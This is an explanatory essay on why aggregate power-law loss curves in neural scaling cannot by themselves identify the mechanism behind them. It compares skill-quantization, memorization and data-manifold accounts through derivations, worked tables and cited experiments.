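# Why aggregate power-law loss curves underdetermine the mechanisms producing them

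## What a loss curve measures and what counts as a mechanism

A neural scaling law is a pattern found by experiment. When a neural network has more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), training data or training steps, its average error on new examples falls along a smooth curve that closely follows a power law. The best-known measurements come from language models, whose developers use these curves to decide how large a model to train and on how much text.

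Nobody has yet settled why the curves have this shape. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list candidate explanations based on the geometry of the data, the way networks pack many features into few dimensions, or the structure of the tasks, and add that architecture and optimizer may also matter. These explanations differ about what happens in training, but several lead to the same curve. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations equally well.

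### The loss and its floor

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss on each token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 nats if it was 0.01.

An aggregate loss curve plots the mean per-token loss over all the test data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) averaged over contexts of 1,024 tokens and set aside about 660 million tokens of web text for testing. A single point on such a curve can average hundreds of millions of predictions. The mean falls by the same amount whether the loss drops by 0.02 nats on every token or by 1 nat on one token in fifty.

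The mean loss cannot reach zero, because text is not fully predictable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that the expected loss exactly equals the entropy of the text plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The entropy depends only on the text, so more scale can remove only the divergence, which is never negative. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call the entropy the irreducible loss and the divergence the reducible loss, which is also called excess loss. The excess loss is an average even within a single passage, because the loss can be written as a mean over context positions, each with its own entropy and divergence (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*).

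For a resource R the usual form of the law is

L(R) = L∞ + C·R^−α

where L∞ is the floor, C a constant and α the scaling exponent, written α_N for parameters, α_D for data and α_S for training steps. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives

log(L − L∞) = log C − α·log R

which is a straight line of slope −α. With the floor left in, the line bends. Differentiation gives the slope of log L against log R at any point:

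−α·(L − L∞)/L

The apparent exponent is thus the true exponent multiplied by the fraction of the loss that lies above the floor, and it shrinks towards zero as the loss approaches the floor.

### Two historical fits

Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss with no floor term. They found exponents of α_N ≈ 0.076 for parameters and α_D ≈ 0.095 for data, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors. With that α_N, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. They knew a floor had to exist, because natural language has non-zero entropy, but their models showed no sign of approaching it. Henighan and colleagues later fitted floors for images and video but still could not obtain a meaningful one for language.

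Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced the model Chinchilla, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and did include a floor:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They read 1.69 nats as the entropy of natural text. The term in N is the shortfall of a perfectly trained network of limited size, and the term in D the shortfall from limited training on limited data. (They fitted smoothed training loss, which estimates test loss without bias when the network sees each token only once.)

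So the two exponents describe different quantities, 0.076 the total loss and 0.34 the excess. The table applies the slope formula to Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, assuming unlimited data. The true exponent is 0.34 in every row.

| Parameters | Excess loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.77 | 2.46 | 0.107 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 2.04 | 0.059 |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 1.85 | 0.030 |

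*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports that fitting a loss curve without the floor can easily understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the 2022 equation after finding that the published values describe the reconstructed data poorly, but the curve bends regardless of the exact values.

Where a measured curve flattens also depends on what the experimenter keeps fixed. With 10 billion training tokens, the data term in the equation above stays at 0.65 nats however large the network grows, so a sweep over model size would level off at about 2.34 nats rather than 1.69. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore fit a separate floor for each fixed amount of data.

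### Three levels of mechanism

A mechanism is whatever produces the curve. Researchers look for it in the statistics of the data, the dynamics of learning, and the computation the trained network performs. An aggregate curve is weak evidence at each of these levels, for different reasons.

A mechanism in the data is a regularity of the text. Word frequencies, for example, follow Zipf's law, falling roughly as a power of a word's rank, and many theoretical models derive the power law in the loss from power laws like this one. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, call the statistical structure of data a leading hypothesis for the origin of the power law in the loss. But a regularity in the data affects the curve only through the learner, and appears there as little more than an exponent. One theory derives α from the dimension of the surface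 on which the data lie, another from how quickly the frequencies of different tasks fall off. Suitable values of either quantity yield the same α, so α alone cannot identify both the kind of regularity and its strength.

Learning dynamics describe how a network changes during training, such as whether it picks up pieces of knowledge abruptly or approaches its target gradually. Kaplan and colleagues interpreted the power law in training steps (α_S ≈ 0.76) as reflecting the interplay between the optimizer and the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of the network's parameters. A curve plotted against parameters or data gives almost no information about these dynamics, because it includes only one number from each finished run and leaves out the order in which the network learned things. A curve plotted against steps follows a run through time, but it averages over tokens whose losses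 may have dropped at different times, and many sudden drops can add up to a smooth decline if they are suitably staggered.

The learned computation is the procedure a trained network carries out. It might rely on general circuits, which help on many kinds of input, or on many narrow circuits that each help on only a few. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that takes networks apart to find such circuits. Averaging is an obstacle to identifying the computation from the loss, but a bigger one is that the loss depends only on the network's output probabilities. For example, one program might add numbers by carrying digits, while another looks up every sum in a stored table. Their answers could differ on a sum outside the table, but they are identical on any test whose sums are all in it, so even a complete record of the loss on each item could not distinguish the programs.

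An answer at one level seldom determines the answers at the others. Zipf's law in the text is compatible with both abrupt and gradual learning, and either kind of learning might produce general or narrow circuits.

### Underdetermination, identifiability and odds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces the idea with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it is consistent with one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and several other baskets. A mean loss is a total of this kind, so it rules out some combinations of terms but is consistent with many others. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar comparison, noting that the smooth growth of an economy does not indicate the particular technologies behind it.

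The encyclopedia distinguishes two kinds of underdetermination. Holist underdetermination arises when a prediction fails and the failure does not show which of several assumptions was wrong. Contrastive underdetermination, the kind that concerns loss curves, arises when the same body of evidence supports several theories.

The statistical concept of identifiability makes this problem precise. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), which concerns models in biology, defines a model as identifiable if different settings of its parameters predict different distributions of observations. A model is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would determine its parameters. The paper's simplest example of a model that fails this condition is the function θ₁·exp(θ₂x + θ₃), where raising θ₁ and lowering θ₃ to match leaves the output unchanged at every x. A theory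 of scaling can fail in the same way. If it sets the constant C equal to the number of skills a network can learn times the loss at stake in each, then doubling the number of skills and halving the loss per skill leaves the curve unchanged.

Practical identifiability concerns whether finite, noisy data can determine a model's parameters. Preston and colleagues give the example 1 + 1/θ. When θ is large, even big changes in it hardly affect the output, and noise hides them. The floor for language in the 2020 measurements looks like an example of this, since the loss was still too far above the floor for the fit to locate it. In *On structural and practical identifiability*, Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) consider practical identifiability the harder problem in modelling experimental data.

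More informative data can fix a practical failure of identifiability, but according to *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018), a structural failure persists unless the experimenter changes what the experiment measures. A hundred more training runs would sharpen the estimate of α but would not separate the number of skills from the loss at stake in each. Measuring the loss on one skill would separate them. Strictly, identifiability concerns the settings of one model and underdetermination concerns rival theories, but underdetermination can be treated as an identifiability problem if the choice of mechanism counts as one more unknown setting.

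A developer can still forecast loss well by extrapolating the curve without knowing what produces it. Parameters that the data cannot identify may make no difference to predictions under conditions like those of the original fit, but Preston and colleagues warn that they can become critical when someone uses the model outside those conditions.

Bayes' rule states the point in terms of odds. For two mechanisms A and B,

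P(A | curve)/P(B | curve) = [P(curve | A)/P(curve | B)] × [P(A)/P(B)]

If A and B give the observed curve the same probability, the ratio in the first bracket is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought abrupt learning was three times as likely as gradual learning before seeing the curve should still think so afterwards.

Two mechanisms can fit a loss curve equally well without making it equally probable. Suppose mechanism A spreads its probability evenly over exponents between 0 and 1, and mechanism B spreads its probability evenly over exponents between 0 and 0.2. Both allow α_D = 0.095, but B gives it five times the probability density, so observing it shifts the odds fivefold towards B. The curve can therefore support a theory that fixes the exponent in advance over one with an adjustable exponent. It also counts against any mechanism that predicts a different shape. When Barkeshli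 and colleagues varied the amount of data, the best power laws had mean squared errors 50 to 100 times smaller than the best exponential fits.

### The argument and its scope

The argument for underdetermination has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Several mechanisms imply the same aggregate loss curve.
2. The observed aggregate loss curve is all the evidence in use.
3. That evidence therefore cannot choose among those mechanisms.

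This conclusion is relative to a set of observations and does not make mechanisms unknowable. Neural networks are unusually open to inspection because, as Simon and colleagues point out, researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value. The argument also does not rest on the sweeping thesis that all evidence underdetermines every theory, which Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, dismisses as little more than speculation built on a poor account of induction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes, the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that two theories with the same observable consequences today may have different ones when instruments or background knowledge improve. Any claim that two theories are equivalent in this way therefore has to be established case by case.

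To meet that burden, the first premise needs derivations, from mechanisms that really are incompatible, of curves that agree in both exponent and general shape to within measurement error. The premise also assumes that the observed curve is a power law. Lavie and colleagues caution that exponents can change with how a network learns and how the data are prepared, and that the functional form may be an artifact of overly constrained fits. If so, small departures from a power law might favour one mechanism over another, and a theory would deserve less credit for deriving an exact power law.

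The second premise describes a choice about what to measure, and it no longer holds if a researcher also records the losses on individual tokens, saves checkpoints during training, or examines the weights.

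## Many separately learned skills: why the average hides how each is learned

Many different mechanisms could describe a network that learns separate skills, common ones early and rare ones late. These mechanisms share the same assumption about how often each skill is needed in the data, but differ in how the network learns any one skill, which might happen in a sudden jump or by slow improvement throughout training. Almost all of them produce the same power law in the mean loss.

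### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a language model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta after Max Planck's packets of energy. A quantum, or skill, might be a single fact or a procedure such as continuing a numerical sequence.

The model makes three assumptions. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which skills it has. Networks learn skills in order of usefulness, so a bigger network or a longer training run simply gets further down one fixed list. And the share of predictions that use the k-th skill on the list falls as a power of its rank:

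p_k = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α)

The denominator, the Riemann zeta function, is the sum of k^−(1+α) over all k, and it makes the shares add up to one.

Suppose that every prediction relies on one skill, with a loss of b nats if the network lacks that skill and a nats if it has it. A network with the first n skills then has mean loss

L_n = a + (b − a)·Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ a + [(b − a)/(α·ζ(1+α))]·n^−α

where the last step replaces the sum by the integral of k^−(1+α) from n to infinity, which is n^−α/α. The floor is a. The excess loss is proportional to the share of predictions that need a skill the network doesn't have.

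To get scaling laws out of this, the model has to say how many skills a given resource buys. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and so

α_N = α

For data, assume that a network needs some threshold number τ of relevant examples before it learns a skill. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k that use skill k, so the last skill learned is the one for which D·p_n = τ. Solving for n gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)), and putting that into n^−α gives

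α_D = α/(1+α)

With α = 1, doubling the parameters halves the excess loss, but doubling the data cuts it by only 29%, because most of the added data is more examples of skills the network already has. If the number of training steps a skill needs is proportional to 1/p_k, the same algebra gives α_S = α/(1+α). The model therefore ties α_N to α_D, and researchers can test this relation using fitted exponents.

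The data step, n ∝ D^(1/(1+α)), has a counterpart in linguistics called Heaps' law, under which the vocabulary of a text grows as a power of its length. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) describes the common view that Heaps' law follows directly from Zipf's law, with an exponent equal to one over the Zipf exponent. This is the same relation with distinct words in place of skills, though the paper adds that the derivation has some complications.

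The loss still roughly follows a power law when skills differ in how much loss is at stake. Michaud and colleagues also tried a version in which the loss on an unlearned skill is −log p_k, which is higher for rarer skills. The excess loss then gains a term proportional to n^−α·log n, which bends the curve slightly, though the bend is hard to see when n is large.

### A learner that only memorizes

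Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived the data exponent from a learner that does not generalize at all. Each input is one item from an infinite list, and each item has a fixed label. The learner stores every pair it sees. It answers correctly if the next item is already in its table and fails if the item is new. An item of frequency p is missing from n random examples with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected error is

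E_n = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^n ≈ Σ p_k·e^(−n·p_k)

With Zipfian frequencies this falls as n^−α/(1+α), the exponent that the quantization model gives for data.

In the quantization model, a skill's loss stays constant until the τ-th example and then drops to zero, whereas in Hutter's formula the expected loss on each item decays exponentially from the first example. But in any single run, Hutter's learner knows nothing about an item until it first appears and everything about it afterwards. The exponential comes from averaging these jumps over random training sets, in which the item first appears at different times. A smooth loss curve for a single skill can therefore hide abrupt learning, even before the losses on different skills are added together.

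Hutter tested the idea on real word frequencies. He took the first 20,469 words of a book and computed the learning curve for a task that assigns a label to each word. A power law fitted the curve reasonably well but not perfectly. The text has a finite number of distinct words, more than half of which occur only once, so the curve is a finite sum of exponentials, many of them with equal rates. At larger sample sizes the error fell faster than the fitted law because the learner was running out of words to learn. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning, but suspects that it captures at least one true reason for scaling with data.

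### Sudden drops under a smooth mean

Neither derivation involves an actual network. To test whether a network would behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a task called multitask sparse parity. The input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits. Exactly one of them is on, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must perform. Each subtask has its own set of three positions among the other 100 bits, and the right answer is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. Parity suits this test because knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help in guessing the answer. The subtasks follow Zipfian frequencies with α = 0.4, which makes the most common about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest.

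The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and were trained on 500 subtasks for 200,000 steps. Separate experiments limited the training set to between 10,000 and 5 million examples. The mean loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, as parameters, data or steps increased. But the loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau, dropped sharply, then levelled off near zero, usually earlier for more common subtasks. The mean was smooth because it combined many drops that happened at different points.

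The measured exponents agreed only loosely with the theory. For scaling with training steps, the theory predicts α_S ≈ 0.29, but the experiment gave about 0.45. Part of the reason is that the time needed to learn a subtask grew as p^−0.81 rather than p^−1, so the network learned rare subtasks sooner than expected. For scaling with data, the measured exponent was too high when α was small. The researchers suspect the cause was their stopping rule, which ended training before the network had learned some subtasks. When they also counted subtasks learned after that point, the total grew roughly as D^(1/(1+α)), as predicted.

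In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) used the same task with five skills and replaced the network with equations they could solve. After they fitted one constant to a network trained on a single skill, the equations predicted when a two-layer network would learn each of the five. They also trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and found that the time at which it began to learn the k-th skill grew as k^(1+α).

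So smooth power laws can come from sudden learning, at least on purpose-built data. However, the algebra shows that a smooth power law is not by itself evidence of sudden learning.

### The shape of single-skill learning drops out

Let R be the amount of training, in examples or steps, so that R·p_k is the amount relevant to skill k. Let g(u) be the single-skill curve, the share of one skill's loss still remaining after an amount u of relevant training. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0. In units of the loss at stake per use, the excess loss is

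E(R) = Σ p_k·g(R·p_k)

In the quantization model, g is a step that drops from 1 to 0 at u = τ, while g(u) = e^−u for Hutter's learner.

Write p_k = A·k^−(1+α), with A = 1/ζ(1+α). If many skills contribute, an integral over k can replace the sum:

E(R) ≈ ∫₁^∞ A·k^−(1+α) · g(R·A·k^−(1+α)) dk

Now substitute u = R·p = R·A·k^−(1+α), which sorts the skills by how much relevant training they have had instead of by rank. Then

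p = u/R

k = (R·A/u)^(1/(1+α))

|dk| = [1/(1+α)] · (R·A)^(1/(1+α)) · u^(−1/(1+α) − 1) du

The factor p contributes R^−1 and the factor dk contributes R^(1/(1+α)). Multiplied together they give R^−α/(1+α), and what remains is

E(R) ≈ [A^(1/(1+α))/(1+α)] · R^−α/(1+α) · ∫ u^−1/(1+α)·g(u) du

The integral runs from 0 to R·A, so its upper limit goes to infinity as R grows. If the integral converges, it approaches a constant. The exponent depends only on α, and the shape of g affects only that constant, whether g changes abruptly or gradually.

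With α = 1, the weight inside the integral is u^−1/2 and the exponent is 0.5. The table gives three very different single-skill curves.

| Single-skill curve g(u) | Value of the integral | Excess loss at R = 10,000 | Excess loss at R = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step: 1 until u = 1, then 0 | 2 | 0.0078 | 0.00078 |
| e^−u | √π ≈ 1.77 | 0.0069 | 0.00069 |
| 1/(1+u) | π ≈ 3.14 | 0.0122 | 0.00122 |

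In every row a hundredfold increase in training divides the excess loss by ten. On log axes the three curves are parallel lines.

The height of the power law does not identify how each skill is learned, because it also depends on the loss at stake in each skill, which nobody knows independently, and on where the step happens. A step at u = c has the integral 2√c, which equals the exponential's √π when c = π/4, or about 0.79. A network that learns every skill in one jump after π/4 units of relevant training therefore has the same power law, constant included, as one that improves exponentially on every skill from the start. A step at π²/4, about 2.47, gives the same power law as g(u) = 1/(1+u). Any g for which the integral converges has a matching step.

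The two losses match exactly when the sum over skills is replaced by an integral. Under step learning, the sum itself still falls in steps, but they are very small. At R = 10,000, with the threshold at π/4, the step learner has learned 87 skills, and its excess loss differs from the exponential learner's by about half a percent.

The same calculation applies to network size. Suppose the share of skill k's loss that remains in a network of N parameters depends only on k/N, so the network can partly learn skills near the edge of its capacity. With Zipfian frequencies, this is equivalent to replacing R with N^(1+α), and the exponent becomes α. So we also can't tell from the curve of loss against parameters whether capacity runs out sharply or gradually.

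Nam and colleagues compare two learning rules. In their main model, the strength of each skill is the product of two parameters, representing two layers of a network. Growth in one parameter speeds up growth in the other, so each skill goes through a long plateau and then rises rapidly. When they replace the product with a single parameter, the plateau disappears and every skill starts improving exponentially right away. Both versions have the same scaling exponents for time, data and parameter count, even though someone watching a single skill could immediately tell them apart.

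### The same fact on a logarithmic axis

There is a more visual way to see why g vanishes. Let x = log R, and let y = −log p be the rarity of a skill. Since g depends only on the product R·p, it depends only on x − y. On a logarithmic axis, then, all skills have learning curves of the same shape, and a rarer skill's curve simply sits further to the right. The aggregate is a weighted sum of shifted copies:

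E(x) = ∫ m(y)·h(x − y) dy

Here h(z) = g(e^z) is the single-skill curve plotted on the log axis, and m(y) is the loss that depends on skills of rarity y. This operation is called a convolution. Blurring a photograph is another example, with m as the scene and h as the lens blur.

Zipfian frequencies make m an exponential. Moving one unit along the y axis multiplies the density of skills by e^(1/(1+α)) and divides the use of each by e, so m(y) ∝ e^−sy with s = α/(1+α). Putting this into the convolution and writing z = x − y gives

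∫ e^−sy·h(x − y) dy = e^−sx · ∫ e^sz·h(z) dz

which is the same exponential times a constant. An exponential is the one kind of declining scene that looks the same through any lens, apart from its brightness. And an exponential in log R is a power law in R.

A curve that departs from a pure power law has more features, but nothing in it dictates which of them belong to the skill distribution and which to the single-skill curve. Take the aggregate curve 1/(1+R). It could come from skills of equal frequency, each improving as 1/(1+R). It could equally come from skills that improve exponentially at many different rates w, with a share e^−w of the loss in skills of rate w, because

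∫₀^∞ e^−w·e^−wR dw = 1/(1+R)

If skill frequencies are adjustable, skills learned in abrupt steps can reproduce any falling curve, because each drop can be explained by assuming that enough skills are learned at that point. Exponential learners are more constrained. A sum of decaying exponentials always flattens as R increases, so a plateau followed by a steep fall would rule them out. An aggregate curve can therefore sometimes exclude a particular form of gradual learning, but no falling curve can exclude abrupt learning unless other evidence establishes the frequencies. This makes a good fit to the quantization model weak support for its claim that skills are discrete. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that an underlying smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

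### What the exponent does depend on

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general version of the invariance. It describes training as a boundary that advances down the ranked list of skills. The paper uses α for the whole Zipf exponent, which is written 1+α here, so the formulas below are converted. It proves two results that bear on the single-skill curve.

The first concerns the number of examples a skill needs. If the learner must meet a skill m times, the boundary moves back by a constant factor and the data exponent stays at α/(1+α). The number of occurrences of a rare skill follows a Poisson distribution, so g(u) in the derivation above is the probability that a Poisson count with mean u falls below m. With α = 1, raising m from 1 to 10 raises the integral from 1.77 to about 6.25. This makes the excess loss 3.5 times as high at every training set size,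 so the two loss curves are parallel lines on a log-log plot.

The threshold does affect the scatter between runs, which the mean discards. A skill that needs one example is learned at a point that varies widely from run to run, whereas one that needs hundreds is learned at nearly the same point each time. This is why a high threshold produces less noisy curves than Hutter's learner, as Michaud and colleagues note.

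The second result concerns training steps. Zou and colleagues let the remaining share of a skill's loss after S steps be g(c·S·p^β), for any g that falls fast enough, with c a constant. The new quantity β measures how strongly frequency speeds up learning. The substitution goes through as before and gives

α_S = α/[(1+α)·β]

with g again confined to the constant. Setting β = 1 recovers the earlier formula.

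The exponent thus depends on how learning speed varies with frequency, but not on the shape of learning. β isn't universal. The researchers derive β ≥ 2 for a simplified kind of deep network, and measured about 2.03 in a small network by tracking the boundary, but inferred values from 1.65 to 2.49 from loss curves. In the sparse parity experiment, learning times that grow as p^−0.81 correspond to β = 0.81. An exponent measured against steps therefore cannot identify α alone. For example, α = 0.4 with β = 1 gives α_S ≈ 0.29, and so does α = 4/3 with β = 2. Measuring the data exponent as well would help, because it doesn't depend on β in this theory.

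The paper's opening theorem is weaker than it looks. It assumes that the boundary between learned and unlearned skills becomes relatively sharper as resources grow, which is false for exponential learning. With α = 1, the rank at which 90% of the loss remains is always about 4.7 times the rank at which 10% remains, however long training lasts. The proof also drops a constant error term that does not shrink. The invariance follows from the later proof, which uses the change of variables above and neither assumes a sharpening boundary nor drops the error term.

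Zou and colleagues tested the data formula on a two-layer network that had to reproduce 1,000 separate tokens. As they varied the Zipf exponent, the predicted data exponent went from 0.231 to 0.524 and the measured one from 0.240 to 0.550. The agreement is good, but the researchers designed the task so that learning one token has no bearing on any other. The result therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether language has this structure.

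### Where the invariance breaks down

The integral has to converge, and for that g must fall faster than the aggregate does. Take α = 1, where the aggregate exponent should be 0.5, and suppose that each skill improves only as (1+u)^−0.3. The integral of u^−1/2·(1+u)^−0.3 is infinite. For large R the sum instead becomes

E(R) ≈ R^−0.3 · Σ p_k^0.7

and the roles are reversed. The exponent now comes from the single-skill curve, and the frequencies of the skills survive only in the constant. An observer who read 0.3 as α/(1+α) would infer a Zipf distribution that isn't there.

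This condition is fairly weak for language models. Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent was 0.095, so any single-skill curve that falls faster than R^−0.095 satisfies it. Noise does not obviously violate it either. Hutter found that random label errors add a term that falls as 1/n for squared loss, much faster than the aggregate, and expects the same for the log loss used in language modelling.

A more serious worry is additivity. The sum Σ p_k·g(R·p_k) assumes that each prediction's loss belongs to one skill and that skills don't affect one another's learning. Real skills may build on each other. A network can hardly learn to multiply long numbers before it can multiply digits, so when it learns a skill depends on more than that skill's frequency. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a hierarchy of dependencies might make more sense than a list. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically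 compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares Hutter's learner with a model whose data come from layers of hidden rules. A network can't infer those rules until it has enough examples to detect the correlations they create, and its learning curve is S-shaped, with the steep part at a definite number of examples. Experiments with deep image-recognition networks confirmed this shape. Hierarchy alone can therefore remove the power law, and the algebra above doesn't guarantee one when skills depend on each other.

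Replacing the sum with an integral also requires many skills. When a step learner acquires its n-th skill, the excess loss drops by a fraction of about α/n. With α = 1, that is 20% at the fifth skill and 1% at the hundredth. With a small α, the steps become hard to see much sooner. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 on the Pythia family of language models. If α had that value, even the tenth skill would lower the excess loss by less than 1%.

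If the list of skills is finite, the loss curve steepens as the network approaches the end of it, because there is no further tail of rarer skills to keep the loss up. Nam and colleagues derive a correction for this and find that it matters most when α is small. The steepening probably explains much of the mismatch in the sparse parity experiment. Allowing for β = 0.81 raises the predicted α_S only from 0.29 to 0.35, still short of the measured 0.45. But with 500 subtasks and α = 0.4, the excess loss after n subtasks is proportional to n^−0.4 − 500^−0.4, so by the time the network has learned 50 of them, the local slope against n is already 0.66 instead of 0.4. Beyond the end of the list, only the rarest skills still contribute to the excess loss, and the curve takes on the shape of g, as the exponential tail in Hutter's word experiment illustrates. This part of the curve would be a good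 place to look for evidence about how a single skill is learned, but no one can train a language model that far.

### A hard case: geometric frequencies

Suppose frequencies fall geometrically, p_k ∝ e^−γk, so that each skill is rarer than the one before by a fixed factor. This decline is much steeper than under Zipf's law. Zou and colleagues dismiss this case, arguing that learning would saturate almost immediately.

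Against data that is not what happens. The number of skills with frequencies between p and p + dp is dp/(γp), and the substitution u = R·p gives

E(R) ≈ (1/γ)·∫ g(R·p) dp = [1/(γR)]·∫ g(u) du

The excess loss still follows a power law, with exponent 1, and g again affects only the constant. Hutter obtained 1/(γn) for the memorizing learner. The loss saturates quickly only as the number of parameters grows, where the excess falls exponentially. A network with room for n skills cannot learn those beyond the nth, and their contribution to the loss is proportional to e^−γn. Both results match the Zipfian formulas in the limit of large α, where α/(1+α) approaches 1 and α_N grows without bound.

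The integral can also be a poor approximation when skill frequencies are geometric, because only a few skills are partly learned at any moment. If each skill is half as common as the last, step learners with a threshold at u = 1 produce a staircase in the excess loss, which halves each time the training set doubles. The steps persist at any scale. For exponential learners with the same frequencies, the ripple around the 1/R line is only about one part in 100,000. In this case, the aggregate curve would show how the network learns each skill.

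The measured curves don't look like this case. Data exponents for language are far below 1, and the loss falls with network size as a slow power law, not exponentially. If a network does learn separate skills, these facts suggest that the skills' frequencies have a heavier tail than a geometric distribution. With a heavy tail, the staircase and the smooth curve are again nearly identical.

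## Gradual approximation of a smooth function: the same curve without separate skills

A smooth power law can also come from a network that has no separate skills to learn. Suppose the network only has to approximate one smooth function, and extra parameters let it do this more finely. The error then shrinks a little everywhere as the network grows. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, worked out the resulting loss curve, a power law whose exponent depends on the number of dimensions in the data.

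### Cutting a surface into cells

Take a function of d variables, each between 0 and 1. A crude approximator cuts the input space into cubes of side s and outputs one constant in each. It needs one parameter per cube, so

N = s^−d, or s = N^(−1/d)

If the function has a limited slope, the approximation error within a cube is at most proportional to s, and the squared error is at most proportional to s². The loss therefore falls at least as fast as N^(−2/d).

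Neural networks can do better. Many are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network computes a piecewise-linear function, which can match the target's slope in each cell as well as its height. Only the curvature is left over, so the error shrinks as s² and the squared error as s⁴:

L ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

Language models minimize cross-entropy instead of squared error, but the exponent is the same. The excess loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so it grows as the square of the error when the error is small.

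This exponent would be close to zero if d were in the thousands, as it is for raw images or text. Sharma and Kaplan assume that the network first maps its inputs onto a surface of much lower dimension, the data manifold, which keeps only the features relevant to the task. The intrinsic dimension d is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on that surface. For example, each photograph of an object on a turntable, lit by a lamp of adjustable brightness, has thousands of pixels, but together the photographs form a two-dimensional surface.

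Halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many parameters. If d is 12, that is 4,096 times as many, and the excess loss falls by a factor of 16. This would also explain why power laws hold over such a wide range of network sizes, since even a modest gain in resolution requires a network several orders of magnitude larger.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to training data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. The distance from a test point to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), which for piecewise-linear approximation gives α_D = 4/d, the same exponent as for parameters. The skill account instead predicts different exponents, α for parameters and α/(1+α) for data.

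Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on functions whose dimension they could control. A randomly initialized "teacher" network defined a function of 2 to 19 inputs, and "student" networks of various sizes learned to imitate it. 4/α closely matched the intrinsic dimension measured inside the students. When they replaced squared error with the p-th power of the error, the exponent became 2p/d, as the theory predicts. A small image classifier also fitted the formula well, though the power laws on three other image datasets were less clean. Bahri and colleagues varied the amount of data and confirmed the relation for teachers and students, but found it less clear on standard image datasets.

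The formula gives only a lower bound, α ≥ 4/d, because functions with special structure can be easier to approximate than others of the same dimension. Sharma and Kaplan built an example by adding the outputs of two teacher networks, each with its own three inputs. The measured dimension was about 6, but 4/α stayed near 3, since a student network could learn the two parts separately.

### Two readings of one exponent

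Any exponent measured against parameter count has at least two interpretations. It is the α in the frequencies k^−(1+α) in the skill account and 4/d in the manifold account.

| Measured α_N | Skill frequencies | Dimension from d = 4/α | Dimension from d = 2/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | k^−1.34 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.076 | k^−1.076 | 52.6 | 26.3 |

The last column is included because theorists disagree about the numerator of the exponent. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses a bound of N^(−2/d) for cross-entropy and infers a dimension of about 5.7 from Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent. So even someone sure that the data form a manifold could not get its dimension from the curve without first establishing how the network approximates functions on it.

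Sharma and Kaplan used 0.076, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues had measured for language models, and concluded that text should have at least about 53 dimensions. But the manifold derivation concerns the excess loss, whose exponent is 0.34 rather than 0.076. With 0.34, the required dimension falls to about 12.

### Independent estimates of dimension and frequency

An independent measurement of d could in principle distinguish this mechanism from others that produce the same curve. To estimate d, Sharma and Kaplan recorded the activations in a trained network's last hidden layer, one vector per input, and compared each vector's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, a fraction μ^−d of points have a second neighbour more than μ times as far away as the first, so the two distances become more alike as d increases.

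They measured a dimension of at least 90 for a 117-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, using the last token of each of 10,000 passages. Using the 1,024 tokens of a single passage, they got about 7. They suggest that the manifold's structure may depend on scale, so that no single dimension describes it well. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 15 to 22 dimensions for models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

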